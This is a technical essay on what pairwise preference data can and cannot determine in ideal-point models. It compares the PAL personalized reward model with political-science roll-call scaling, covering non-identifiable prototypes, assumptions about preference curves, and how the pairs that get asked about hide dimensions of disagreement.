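The data only partly determine the coordinates of PAL's latent space. The map $f$ sends both responses and ideal points into that space, and the score depends only on distances there. We could add a rotation, reflection or shift at the end of $f$ without changing any distance. The seventeenth coordinate in one training run therefore need not correspond to the seventeenth in another. This is a problem only if someone interprets individual axes.

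Two further freedoms are more serious because they affect the numbers a developer would want to interpret. Both follow from PAL's published formulas, not from its experiments.

### The same users with different prototypes

PAL-A, the version with a true ideal point, places each user at a weighted average of the prototypes. Different combinations of prototypes and weights that produce the same ideal point give the same score.

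Suppose two users have ideal points at −0.5 and +0.5 on a line. With prototypes at −1 and +1, the user at +0.5 has weights of 25 and 75 per cent, since $0.25\times(-1)+0.75\times1=0.5$. With prototypes at −2 and +2, the same user has weights of 37.5 and 62.5 per cent. The weights change but the ideal points do not, so all predictions for both users stay the same.

| Prototypes | Right-hand weight, user at −0.5 | Right-hand weight, user at +0.5 |
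|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| −1 and 1 | 25% | 75% |
| −2 and 2 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| −10 and 10 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| −0.5 and 3 | 0% | 29% |

The first row describes the two users as opposite types, while the fourth describes both as nearly even mixtures. Neither user could make a comparison that would support one description over the other.

In general, any set of $K$ prototypes fits equally well if every user's ideal point lies in the region the prototypes span. With three prototypes, any triangle that contains all the users will do. If the users fill out $K-1$ dimensions, we can choose $K(K-1)$ numbers freely within the limits set by the users' positions, which matches Rivers's $d(d+1)$ with $d=K-1$. Here, though, the weights cannot be negative, which limits how far the prototypes can move inward but not how far they can move outward.

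Users who match a prototype exactly remove this freedom only if the developer knows that they match. Suppose there are users at −1 and +1. Prototypes at −1 and +1 match them exactly, but prototypes at −2 and +2 fit just as well if each user puts 75 per cent weight on the nearer prototype and 25 per cent on the other. If the developer assumes that every prototype coincides with some user, the prototypes must be at the outermost users, and only their order remains open. These $K$ users then remove the freedom as Rivers's $d+1$ anchored legislators do. But the developer cannot use the comparisons to test the assumption, and an outermost user may look extreme only because of a few erratic choices.

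Some simulations in *PAL* recover the true prototypes, including when users lie anywhere between them. These results show that training can stop at the right answer, but not that the comparisons rule out wider prototypes, which is the main reason to be careful with them.

The choice of prototypes does matter for new users. Suppose a newcomer's ideal point is 1.5 and the responses are at 1 and 1.8. With prototypes at −2 and +2, the model can place this user correctly and predict a 54 per cent chance of picking the response at 1.8. With prototypes at −1 and +1, it cannot place anyone beyond 1, so the highest probability it can give for that pick is 35 per cent. The original users' comparisons cannot show which model will serve such newcomers better.

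PAL gives a new user who has made no comparisons the average weights of the training users, which produces the same ideal point whichever prototypes we choose. With equal weights, the new user's ideal point would depend on the prototypes. In the last row of the table, it would be 1.25 instead of 0.

PAL-B, the version without an ideal point, largely avoids the problem because its prototypes for each prompt are vectors of length one. With two prototypes, every user's preference vector lies on the straight line between them, and that line meets the sphere of length-one vectors only at the prototypes. If the map of the responses stays the same, neither prototype can move along that line without changing length. LoRe doesn't fix the length of its basis rewards, so it has the same freedom as PAL-A. PReF and Barreto and colleagues' reward features also allow negative weights, so without further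 restrictions even more sets of features and weights fit equally well.

### An ideal point that moves when nothing else does

The other freedom affects the ideal point itself. Suppose that every embedding has length one and that the map is linear. If we add $\lambda$ times the identity matrix $I$ to $M$, the part of the log odds that is common to all users changes by

$$\lambda\left(\lVert e_2\rVert^2-\lVert e_1\rVert^2\right)=\lambda(1-1)=0.$$

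The personal part depends on $Ma$, so we can keep it the same by moving the ideal point to

$$a^*=(M+\lambda I)^{-1}Ma.$$

For example, if $M$ is the identity, $\lambda=1$ and the ideal point is $(1,0)$, then the new matrix is $2I$ and the new ideal point is $(0.5,0)$.

| Response | Squared distance from (1, 0) using $I$ | Squared distance from (0.5, 0) using $2I$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
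| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2.5 |

Every squared distance has grown by 0.5, so the differences between them and all the predictions are unchanged. The user's ideal response exists in the first version, at $(1,0)$, but in the second every possible response falls short of the ideal. With $\lambda=-0.5$, the ideal point moves to $(2,0)$. We can choose any $\lambda$ that keeps all squared distances nonnegative.

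If $M$ is not a multiple of the identity, the change can also alter which users are close to each other. Let $M$ have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let three users have ideal points at $(0,0)$, $(0.5,0)$ and $(0,1.1)$. The learned squared distance from the first user is 1 to the second and 1.21 to the third. After we add the identity, these distances become 0.8 and 0.605, so the third user is now nearer. A developer who groups users by distance could get different groups from two versions of the same model.

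Canal and colleagues' proof that $M$ and the ideal points are identifiable does not cover embeddings of length one, because it assumes that the responses come from a distribution spread through the whole volume of the space, and these embeddings all lie on a surface. The simulations in *PAL* used normally distributed items, whose lengths vary. Its two theorems do assume items of length one, but they bound only the prediction error, so the moving ideal point does not contradict them.

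Lengths that vary only slightly help very little. If they range from 0.99 to 1.01, adding the identity to $M$ while keeping $Ma$ the same changes the log odds by at most 0.04. A predicted probability of 50 per cent would change by at most one percentage point, and a developer would need a great many comparisons to detect that change.

One remedy is to report $2Ma$ instead of $a$. It shows the direction in which the user's personal part of the score rises, and it is $(2,0)$ in both versions of the example. Canal and colleagues use the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it a "pseudo-ideal point". Changing $M$ moves the ideal points, but the user weights stay the same because all the prototypes move with the users. Moving the prototypes instead changes the weights without changing the ideal points.

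### Comparisons without names

The discussion so far assumes that the developer knows who made each comparison. Many datasets do not record this, and without it the data leave much more undetermined than the choice of coordinates.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study how well pairwise choices reveal correlations in people's tastes, such as whether those who like one response tend to like another. They assume people's utilities for a set of responses follow a joint normal distribution. For three or more responses, they prove that infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give the same pairwise choice probabilities. In the simplest case, all responses have the same average utility, and every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the correlations are.

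In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show that the ambiguity Halpern and colleagues noted for a single pair can extend to every pair. They consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with one comparison per user. If half the users have one set of weights and the other half have exactly opposite weights, users split evenly on every pair.

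Both papers find that choices among three responses supply the missing information. Suppose three responses lie at −1, 0 and 1 on some feature, and half of the users have a weight of +2 on it and half have −2. Each pair splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about the feature. But when users pick the best of all three, the logistic model predicts that 44 per cent pick each end and 12 per cent pick the middle, whereas each response would get a third if nobody cared. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify all averages and correlations, apart from an arbitrary origin and unit. Chidambaram and colleagues need only one such choice per user, given enough users and enough variety in the responses.

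In one simulation, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used fitted models to predict a new user's choice between two items from that user's ranking of four others. All items had the same average utility, but tastes for them were strongly correlated. The model fitted to pairwise choices was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while the one fitted to best-of-three choices was right 79 per cent of the time. In another simulation, tastes were uncorrelated, but the model fitted to pairwise choices still estimated nonzero correlations.

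The gain on real data was much smaller. On a survey where everyone ranked the same types of sushi, accuracy rose from 65 to 68 per cent, and a model without correlations reached 66. The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. Under the model without correlations, the best two items to offer were fatty tuna and tuna, which tend to please the same people. Under the best-of-three model, one of them was replaced by sea urchin, which is divisive but appeals to people who like tuna less.

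These impossibility results do not fully apply to an ideal-point model with known positions. Suppose everyone in one population has an ideal point of 0, while half of another population is at −1 and half at +1. Both populations split evenly between responses at −0.5 and 0.5. But when the responses are at 0.5 and 1.5, Schönemann and Wang's formula gives the response at 1.5 a 12 per cent chance of being chosen in the first population and 26 per cent in the second. A developer could therefore work out how ideal points are distributed by asking about pairs with different midpoints, without knowing who answered. This method depends entirely on the assumption that liking falls with squared distance. It also fails when the embeddings have length one and $M$ is the identity, because the model then reduces to a weighted sum of features and Chidambaram and colleagues' example applies.

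*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous choices do not reveal the average reward across users either. If a third of users favour response A by a reward gap of 10 and the others favour B by a gap of 1.1, the choices split evenly, although the average gap is 2.6 in favour of A. The choices would also split evenly if every user were indifferent, but the average gap would then be zero.

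*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows how to investigate why users' choices split evenly. The split could come from users who answer inconsistently, from two firmly opposed camps, or from users who have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. Asking some users the same question twice lets us compare how often different users disagree with how often users contradict themselves. Twice the gap between these rates is the paper's measure of persistent disagreement, which runs from 0 to 1. If different users disagree 50 per cent of the time and users contradict themselves 10 per cent of the time, persistent disagreement is 0.8. Letting users decline to choose reveals how many have no preference. The method assumes that a user's two answers are independent apart from the user's stable taste, so users who remember their first answer would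 make disagreement look more persistent than it is.

In the length-one example, the prototypes and the ideal point remain undetermined even if we know which user made each choice and users choose among three responses. Moving the prototypes leaves every user's score for every response unchanged. Changing $M$ adds the same constant to all of a user's scores. Every version therefore gives the same complete ranking of responses for each user.

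### When only predictions matter

A reward model used to rank responses for a known user only has to predict that user's choices, so the ambiguity in origin, direction and stretch is harmless by Skalse and colleagues' standard.

Other uses depend on the coordinates. The table separates the two freedoms, again for the linear case.

| Use | Prototypes move | $M$ changes, embeddings have length one |
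|---|---|---|
| Rank responses for a known user | Same | Same |
| Name a prototype by the responses it favours | Can change | Same |
| Count users with over 70 per cent weight on a prototype | Can change | Same |
| Count users within a set distance of a prototype | Can change | Can change |
| Report the users' average weights | Can change | Same |
| Report the users' average ideal point | Same | Can change |

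With prototypes at −1 and +1, for example, a developer who counts users with more than 70 per cent weight on the right-hand prototype would include the user at +0.5. With prototypes at −2 and +2, the same user has a weight of 62.5 per cent, so the developer would exclude them. A statement such as "most of our users are close to the second prototype" therefore needs a justified rule for choosing the prototypes.

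In the linear case, a user placed at the average ideal point would rank the responses in the same order under every version, so the average is a sound basis for choosing one response for everybody. But its coordinates and its distance from the nearest real response depend on $M$. Canal and colleagues mention that a developer could use a generative model to create an item exactly at a user's ideal point. In the length-one example, that point could be $(0.5,0)$, $(1,0)$ or $(2,0)$, and a generator that accepts embeddings of any length might produce a different item for each.

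Comparing training runs is riskier still. PAL's training starts from random values, so two runs on the same data can learn different prototypes, rotate the latent space differently and number the prototypes in a different order (five prototypes have 120 possible orders). If a user has 75 per cent weight on prototype 1 in January's model and 30 per cent in June's, the user's taste may not have changed. Averaging a user's positions over runs can fail as badly as averaging Kennedy's position over mirror images.

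Comparing the runs by their predictions is safer. A developer can write a fixed set of response pairs, such as a short and a long answer to the same question, and record the probability each model gives to the user picking one response over the other. These probabilities do not depend on the choice of coordinates, so a large change in them reflects a real difference between the two models. Like Jackman's reference roll calls, the pairs work best when their subject is clear to every reader.

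## How much the assumed shape of preference decides

Shifting, stretching or rotating a map of legislators' ideal points changes the coordinates but keeps the assumption that a legislator's support for a policy falls equally fast as the policy moves in either direction from the ideal point. The votes do not establish this symmetry, and if we drop the assumption, they fit any arrangement of the legislators.

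### Any ideal points can fit any votes

Kalandrakis (2006), in *Roll Call Data and Ideal Points*, asked what we can learn from a voting record if all we assume about preferences is that each legislator has an ideal point and a strictly concave utility. In one dimension, such a utility has a single peak and gets steeper away from it. It can fall faster on one side than on the other, and every legislator can have a different curve. Kalandrakis also assumed that legislators always vote for the policy they prefer and that the policies' locations are unknown.

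He proved that a voting record then places no restriction on the ideal points. For any ideal points we choose, we can find one set of policy positions for all legislators, and a strictly concave curve for each, that together explain every vote without error. This holds even in one dimension, no matter how many votes are recorded.

Three roll calls are enough to show how this works. Suppose the nay policies are at −2, −3 and −4 and the yea policies are at 2, 3 and 4, so each pair encloses the one before. Ann's ideal point is −1, and she votes yea, nay, yea. The utilities below explain her votes.

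| Position | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | −20 | −5 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −8 | −16 |

We start with the inner pair, where Ann prefers 2 to −2, so her utility falls more slowly to the right than to the left. The next pair lies farther out, so we can make her utility drop as far as necessary at the position she rejects, which is 3. The third pair works the same way. Each drop makes the curve steeper than before, so it remains strictly concave.

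With the same six policies, a legislator anywhere between −2 and 2 could have any of the eight possible voting records. Bob could be at 1 and vote exactly as Ann does, or share her position at −1 and vote the opposite way every time. With squared distance, however, anyone at −1 should vote nay all three times, because each nay policy is nearer. Fitting the quadratic model would therefore mean moving Ann to the right or treating her yea votes as errors.

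The result holds even if some policies are not extreme. If the legislators have different ideal points, Kalandrakis can place at least one policy in each pair between the outermost ideal points, and the result usually still holds when the policies change slightly.

Kalandrakis illustrated the theorem with six members of the 108th Senate, which held 675 roll calls. W-NOMINATE puts them in a familiar order from left to right. He moved the most liberal and the most conservative of the six to the far left, and the two most moderate to the far right. The theorem implies that some set of policies and concave curves explains all their votes perfectly under this arrangement too.

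We cannot rule out this arrangement from the votes alone, but its perfect fit is no evidence for it. The fit requires a specially made curve for each senator, and we could have made curves that fit any other votes equally well.

### What known positions add

The ideal points are no longer arbitrary if we know where the options are. Suppose a user's liking for answers has a single peak in length, and the user picks a 300-word answer over a 100-word one. The ideal length must be above 100 words, because otherwise the user would have liked the 100-word answer more. If the user also picks 500 words over 900, the ideal must be below 900. If we also assume that liking falls equally fast on both sides of the peak, the range narrows to between 200 and 700 words, the midpoints of the two pairs.

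Kalandrakis's general condition requires that, in every subset of a person's choices, at least one rejected option lies outside the region formed by all weighted averages of the chosen options and the ideal point. A user who picks 100 words over 300 and 900 words over 500 fails this condition wherever we put the ideal point, because both rejected lengths lie between the chosen ones.

*Rationalizable voting* (Kalandrakis, 2010) shows that known positions also let us predict some new choices without assuming a particular curve. For example, the first user above must prefer 100 words to 50.

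Partial knowledge of the policies can help too. In one dimension, knowing the order of all the policies from left to right is enough. Knowing only that some policies recur, as when a bill passes and becomes the existing law in the next vote, can also rule out some voting records in one dimension. In two dimensions it does not restrict the ideal points, because the analyst can place the policies so that none is a weighted average of the others.

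### Identified by assumption

Rivers's proof that the quadratic model is identified is consistent with Kalandrakis's theorem. The quadratic model gives every legislator the same symmetric curve and assumes a distribution for the errors, and these assumptions supply information that the votes do not. Kalandrakis concludes that we can infer from the votes that Senator Nickles is to the right of Senator Dole only if we assume that senators' preferences are symmetric. He accepts that the estimated positions still summarise which senators vote alike.

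The exact curve may matter less than the assumption that everyone shares it. In *Identification of a Semiparametric Item Response Model*, Peress (2012) studied models that do not specify how a person's position translates into the probability of a yea or a right answer. If all people and items share one unknown curve, the positions are identified. If each item has its own curve, a one-dimensional model identifies only the order of the people, not the distances between them. If the model has several dimensions that combine in a weighted sum, the positions are identified even when each item has its own curve. But all these models assume that everyone has the same curve for a given item, and Kalandrakis drops this assumption.

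Proofs of this kind also need checking against the model in use. He (2024), in *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models*, notes that an earlier result for unspecified curves requires conditions that fail for the normal ogive, the probit curve that Clinton and colleagues use for roll calls.

### Evidence on the curve

*The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compares the two usual utility curves, the quadratic curve and NOMINATE's bell curve. In its example, a legislator who wants no new fighter aircraft must choose between buying 998 and buying 1,000. The choice matters a great deal to the legislator under the quadratic curve but hardly at all under the bell curve.

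Carroll and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two curves, with a parameter $\alpha$ that is 0 for a quadratic curve and 1 for a bell curve.

| Votes | Estimated $\alpha$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated with a quadratic curve | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| Simulated with a bell curve | 0.985 | 0.014 |
| 5th Senate (1797–99) | 0.215 | 0.166 |
| 109th Senate (2005–07) | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| Supreme Court, 1953–2008 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

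The evidence also favored the bell curve in every House after 1829, in the European Parliament, in the French Fourth Republic and in California's legislature. Small early chambers provide too few votes to show which shape fits better.

The choice between these curves hardly affects the estimated positions. In the 109th Senate, the quadratic model's positions correlate at 0.950 with the mixture's, and the bell curve's at 0.958. Since the mixture was almost exactly a bell curve, most of the disagreement probably comes from something other than the curve's shape.

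The choice of curve matters more when a decision depends on people far from the options. In one simulation, a party leader proposes bills to a legislature. She gets results closer to her own ideal point under the bell curve, because legislators far from both policies are almost indifferent and more often vote for the farther one.

Carroll and colleagues also dropped the assumption that everyone is equally sensitive to distance. They found that senators with extreme positions were generally more sensitive than moderates. Russ Feingold, a liberal Democrat who sometimes voted with Republicans against his own party, was an exception. The table shows how well the model fits his votes using his own estimated parameters and using those of Tom Harkin, the next most liberal senator. The figures are log-likelihoods, so numbers closer to zero mean a better fit.

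| | Feingold's sensitivity (0.40) | Harkin's sensitivity (0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| Feingold's position (−3.23) | −159.5 | −248.5 |
| Harkin's position (−1.31) | −168.8 | −245.8 |

The far-left position fits Feingold's votes better at the lower sensitivity, while Harkin's more moderate position fits them better at the higher one. So the assumed curve can determine an unusual voter's estimated position even if it makes little difference to the chamber as a whole.

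These results do not test symmetry, because both curves are symmetric. They also depend on an assumed distribution of errors. Kalandrakis proved that, without errors, no finite voting record can distinguish strictly concave preferences from ones that are merely single-peaked, like the bell curve.

Henry and Mourifié (2011), in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, tested the spatial model on Americans who voted for president, senator and representative in the same year, using candidates' positions from earlier roll calls. On a two-dimensional map, each two-candidate race divides the voters with a straight line, and three lines create at most seven regions. There are eight ways to vote in three races, so at least one does not match any ideal point. Too many people voted in ways the model rules out, and Henry and Mourifié rejected it at the 99 per cent level for 2000, 2004 and 2008. They did so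 even after letting voters differ in how they weigh the two dimensions and filling in missing candidate positions in the way most favourable to the model.

The model fits only with an extra term in each candidate's utility for qualities such as competence. This term has a fixed size and is randomly positive or negative. To fit the three elections together, its size must be at least 0.19, about a quarter of the average squared distance between Democratic and Republican candidates. At that minimum, the model fits only if voters give social issues about a third as much weight as the liberal–conservative dimension.

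The rejected model does not allow for voters' mistakes, so the test does not reject models like Schönemann and Wang's, in which distance determines only the probability of a choice. The candidates' positions also come from NOMINATE, which assumes symmetric preferences. But the test shows that a spatial model can fail once the options have fixed positions.

### Embeddings as known positions

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes PAL as directly linking AI alignment to the ideal-point models of political science and psychometrics. PAL observes an embedding for every response, which seems to give it an advantage over a roll-call model, but Kalandrakis's restrictions still depend on some options lying between others. If every embedding has length one, no response is a weighted average of other responses, so by his condition any choices that do not form a cycle fit a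 strictly concave utility with any ideal point of length less than one.

If no shape is assumed, a user with an ideal point at (0.9, 0) could prefer a response at (−1, 0) to one at (1, 0). Their utility would have to fall very steeply over the short distance to (1, 0) and slowly over the long distance to (−1, 0). A model therefore has to assume a shape even when the embeddings are observed. *PAL* assumes that every user's liking falls symmetrically with distance after a shared map $f$ has moved the responses into the latent space. How much this assumes about the original embeddings depends on how flexible $f$ is.

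With a linear map, every user's contours of equal liking are ellipses of the same shape in the embedding space. Canal and colleagues' proof of identification then applies if the link function is known and the responses vary enough.

Merlo and de Paula (2013), in *Identification and Estimation of Preference Distributions When Voters Are Ideological*, assume elliptical contours but let each voter's utility fall with distance at any rate. They prove that election results still determine both the distribution of ideal points and the weights on the dimensions, provided that the candidates' positions are known, vary enough, and are unrelated to the voters' ideal points after accounting for observed local conditions. The result of a two-candidate election shows how many voters lie on each side of a dividing line, and lines in enough different places and directions reveal where the voters are. The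 proof does not help with length-one embeddings and an unweighted distance, because every dividing line then passes through the origin.

### What a network can bend

A network that maps answers to latent positions can change where the ideal point lies. Suppose a user is indifferent between answers of 100 and 900 words. The ideal length is 500 words if the latent position is the number of words, but 300 if it is the logarithm of that number, because 300 is three times 100 and a third of 900. Further comparisons can distinguish the two maps. For example, the user should be indifferent between 200 and 450 words under the logarithmic map, but prefer 450 under the linear one.

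A network with no limit on its size leaves far more freedom in where users can be placed. If three users are at the corners of a triangle, then for any comparison we can draw a line that separates those who picked response 1 from those who picked response 2. We can then place the two responses as mirror images across the line, each on the side of the users who picked it, so that each user is closer to the response they picked. When each response appears in only one comparison, we can repeat this for the whole dataset, whatever the shape of the triangle. For $n$ users, the same method works in $n-1$ dimensions.

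If responses recur, a construction used by Zeitlin and Coupette fits any set of rankings by $n$ users in $n$ dimensions. It places each user far out along a separate axis, and a response's coordinate on that axis is minus its rank for that user. All the users are then equally far apart, even if two have almost the same tastes and another has the opposite ones.

PAL's latent space can have hundreds of dimensions, and its main text experiment trained on ten users, so the number of dimensions does not prevent such arrangements. A wide enough two-layer network can map any finite set of distinct embeddings to any positions.

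In PAL-A, the network also maps the ideal points. With two prototypes, we could give ten users any ten different weights, in any order, and let the network move each ideal point to fit that user's preferences. We could then learn nothing about the users' tastes from their weights. This is close to Kalandrakis's result, although here everyone shares one symmetric curve in the latent space. The argument relies only on PAL-A's formula, but ordinary training may be very unlikely to find such a map.

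Enough data would remove much of this freedom. If every user judged every pair many times and we knew the link function, we would know each user's squared distance to every response, up to a constant for each user. The difference between two users' squared distances to a response is linear in the response's latent position, so enough users determine the responses' positions up to a linear transformation and a shift. The squared distances then rule out stretching. Only rotation, reflection and shift remain undetermined, as long as the users' positions spread across every latent dimension and the responses' positions do not all lie on a surface such as a sphere.

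The weights would still be undetermined. PAL-A usually places each user's ideal point in a part of the embedding space where there is no response, and comparisons of responses do not directly constrain what the network does there. Real users also judge only a few pairs each.

PAL-B is less vulnerable because its score is linear in the user's weights no matter how flexible its networks are. With two prototypes and fully flexible networks, it would have two free coefficients for each pair, like a one-dimensional roll-call model. The weights could shift, stretch or reverse within limits, but the relative distances between users would stay the same.

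PAL's Large version also trains the language model, so the embeddings are no longer fixed. Developers still observe the text of each response, and each text still has the same position for every user. But training now determines which texts are close together, so the positions are not known in advance in the way Kalandrakis's restrictions require.

The theorems in *PAL* and those of Canal and colleagues cover only linear maps of fixed embeddings. They therefore don't cover the models behind PAL's best results on text, which came from training both a two-layer network and the full language model. Peress's proofs allow an unknown nonlinear function, but it acts on a weighted sum of a person's coordinates. PAL-A applies a nonlinear function to the coordinates before it measures distance, so those proofs don't cover it either.

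### Ways to limit the freedom

The limited size of real networks is weak protection on its own. PAL's image model had roughly ten times as many trainable parameters as choices to learn from. A linear map restricts the model much more and may reduce accuracy little or not at all, since a network predicted worse than a linear map in Blair and colleagues' comparison.

Held-out prediction is a better safeguard, because a map that put each training response wherever the choices required would not help predict choices between new responses. PAL-B's Large version predicts test comparisons with high accuracy, so its map has not merely memorised the training data.

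Maps that predict equally well can still imply different ideal points. If nearly all answers have between 250 and 350 words, the logarithm of length is almost a straight line over that range. The logarithmic and linear maps would then predict nearly the same choices but could give different ideal lengths for a user who always picks the longer answer.

Developers can check for this by fitting the model several times, with different types of map and different random starts, and relying on the conclusions that all the accurate versions share. Carroll and colleagues' comparison of curves, which follows the same logic, supports the general arrangement of the Senate but shows that Feingold's position depends on the assumed sensitivity. Repeated fits of a single type of network are weaker evidence because they may all share the same bias.

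Extra data can test the shape directly. Kalandrakis suggests that experts could place policies on a scale, or that analysts could use votes on subjects with a natural scale, such as the minimum wage. Word count is such a scale for response length. If a user rates answers of many lengths, the ratings show which length the user likes most and which shorter and longer lengths the user likes equally. Equal ratings for 100 and 900 words and for 200 and 450 words would support the logarithmic map. This test works even if the steps on the rating scale are uneven, because it uses only which ratings are equal and which are higher.

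Response times could help find such pairs without ratings, since people tend to decide more slowly when they like two options almost equally. But longer answers also take longer to read, so a developer would have to separate reading time from hesitation.

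## How the questions asked shape the axes and the common scale

Even a model with the right preference curve can recover only the differences between people that the questions reveal. If the two responses in every pair have the same length, users' tastes in length never affect their choices, so no method can estimate those tastes. The choice of questions also limits whom we can compare. Legislators in Texas and Ohio vote on different bills, and chatbot users mostly judge responses to their own prompts.

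### Why some divisions leave no trace

In two dimensions, the quadratic model's probability of a yea depends on $\beta_{j1}x_{i1}+\beta_{j2}x_{i2}-\alpha_j$. If $\beta_{j2}$ is zero on every roll call, a legislator's second coordinate affects no vote. If every roll call instead weights the two coordinates in the same proportion, votes depend on only one combination of them. For example, if the coefficients are always a multiple of (2, 1), legislators at (1, 0) and (0, 2) both have $2x_{i1}+x_{i2}=2$, so they vote yea with the same probability on every roll call, although their positions differ on both dimensions.

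On a map, such roll calls divide the chamber along parallel lines. Poole and Rosenthal found that most roll calls since the Second World War come close to this pattern, which is why one dimension describes them well. For example, the 1947 vote on overriding President Truman's veto of the Taft–Hartley labour act divided members almost purely along the first dimension. A few votes divide members along the second dimension instead, as the Senate's final vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 did almost purely. Without votes of the second kind, the same senators would have seemed to differ along only one dimension.

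### One dimension or eight

Poole and Rosenthal's study of Congress from 1789 to 1985 covers 70,234 roll calls and more than ten million choices. One dimension accounts for about 80 per cent of the choices, and a second adds about three percentage points. In the Senate, a third adds one point but requires 77,479 more parameters. Poole and Rosenthal concluded that further dimensions do not help us understand Congress.

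Heckman and Snyder disagreed, finding that issue-specific concerns matter as well as ideology and that congressional voting has too many dimensions for the median voter model to describe. Bohara, Islas Camargo and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental dimensions of U.S. trade policy*, report that Heckman and Snyder found between six and eight dimensions. The extra dimensions come from issues such as civil rights, trade, defence spending and foreign aid.

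The two sides use different standards, and both can be right about the same votes. Suppose that 480 of 500 roll calls follow a left–right line and the other 20 concern trade, which divides members in an unrelated way. A one-dimensional model might predict 90 per cent of the choices on the first group and 60 per cent on the second, or 88.8 per cent overall. A second dimension that raised the trade figure to 90 per cent would add only 1.2 percentage points to the total. A researcher could reasonably omit it from a compact summary, but not from a study of trade.

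Bohara and colleagues tested this on one law, the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988. In the Senate, they found more than one dimension, and economic interest explained the main one better than ideology did. In the House, they found two dimensions, but one dominated, and it mostly followed party. They had only seven roll calls from the Senate and six from the House, too few to estimate individual members' positions precisely.

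In *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl (2016) applied the same idea to votes from 1955 to 2008. They scaled the votes on each bill and each policy area separately, and then in larger groups. Most major bills and policy areas needed several dimensions. Combining votes into larger groups reduced the apparent number of dimensions and made the liberal–conservative one look more dominant. Some of the extra dimensions on single bills may be due to chance, because an additional dimension can fit a small set of votes more easily than a large set.

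*Policy and the Structure of Roll Call Voting in the U.S. House* (2018) reports that a bill's topic predicted held-out votes on final passage from 2009 to 2014 far better than members' ideology scores did. This counts less against the spatial model than it seems to, because a legislator's position is little help in predicting a vote until we know where the bill divides the chamber, and the topic is a clue to that.

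### What reaches the floor

Members of Congress vote on only a small part of what their colleagues propose. Committees and party leaders choose which bills go forward and combine issues into packages. Floor votes can therefore look one-dimensional even if members disagree in many ways.

Talbert and Potoski (2002), in *Setting the Legislative Agenda*, looked for the missing dimensions at a stage before the floor vote. When a member introduces a bill in the House, other members can add their names as cosponsors. Talbert and Potoski applied NOMINATE to cosponsorship and to floor votes in the two Congresses of 1993 to 1996. The floor votes had one dimension, while cosponsorship had at least three and perhaps five. The first was the usual party and ideology dimension. The second had crime control and foreign affairs at one end and civil rights at the other, a third concerned farming and the environment,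 and a fourth concerned fiscal and economic policy.

Both analyses covered the same people, so the difference must come from the bills and the circumstances in which members acted on them. But cosponsoring differs from voting because a member who does not sign a bill may oppose it or may never have read it. Members from farming districts may sign farm bills because they follow the subject closely. Some of the extra dimensions could represent attention rather than disagreement.

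Talbert and Potoski also cite James Snyder's 1992 calculation that a well-chosen single dimension can correctly classify 78 to 87 per cent of floor votes even if the true space has two to four dimensions. Poole and Rosenthal's 80 per cent is within that range, so it does not rule out several dimensions.

### How party conflict hides other disagreements

Dimensions can disappear even when nobody controls the agenda. Imagine two equally large parties whose average positions are $D$ apart on each of two issues. Within each party, positions have a standard deviation of 1, and a member's position on one issue says nothing about their position on the other. Across the whole chamber, the correlation between the two issues is

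$$\frac{(D/2)^2}{1+(D/2)^2}.$$

This is zero when the parties have the same average, 0.69 when $D=3$ and 0.92 when $D=7$. An analyst who looks at the whole chamber could easily mistake the two issues for one.

Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, simulated 3,600 legislatures, each with 101 members and 525 roll calls. The true number of dimensions ranged from 1 to 20, and the parties were up to seven standard deviations apart on one to four of them. The policies were random, so no leader kept any issue off the floor. They then scaled the votes with W-NOMINATE and measured how many fewer mistakes the model made than always guessing the majority side.

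When the simulated parties did not differ, a one-dimensional model fitted as well as it does in the real Senate only if the true number of dimensions was between one and three. When the parties were three standard deviations apart on a few dimensions, the model fitted that well even with 15 true dimensions. The estimated gap in the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the war, was three or four standard deviations.

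Scaling each party separately mostly solved the problem in the simulations. When Aldrich and colleagues did this for the Senate from 1945 to 2010, the trend towards a single dimension, which is clear in the whole chamber, disappeared. The parties may therefore have moved apart without any reduction in the number of issues on which senators differ.

Aldrich and colleagues do not present this comparison as a formal test. They also assume in their simulations that party-splitting votes reach the floor at random, whereas party leaders have good reason to avoid them. Still, the simulations show convincingly that a good one-dimensional fit in a polarised chamber is weak evidence that members disagree about only one thing.

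### Preference data without the disagreement

In a preference dataset, the pairs of responses correspond to bills in a legislature, and whoever generates the pairs sets the agenda. If a developer draws both responses from the same language model with the same settings, they may differ in little but wording. An annotator's preference for blunt answers cannot show up in the choices if no pair compares a blunt answer with a polite one.

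Strict instructions, like those for Pick-a-Pic, can remove disagreement even when the responses differ. If a developer tells labellers to choose the shorter of two correct answers, careful labellers will all choose the same one, whatever their own tastes.

Selecting labellers can have the same effect. Suppose that 70 per cent of the trial pairs differ in accuracy, on which everyone agrees, and 30 per cent differ only in length. If the researchers prefer short answers, labellers who prefer long ones will agree with them on 70 per cent of the pairs, and a rule that requires at least 75 per cent agreement will exclude them all. If only 20 per cent of the pairs differed in length, the same labellers would agree on 80 per cent and pass.

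PAL needed only one prototype to model the choices that Pick-a-Pic's participants made between its images under its instructions. This does not show that people agree about images in general. Before concluding that users agree, a developer would need to have a broad group of people judge varied pairs by their own standards, with several people judging each pair.

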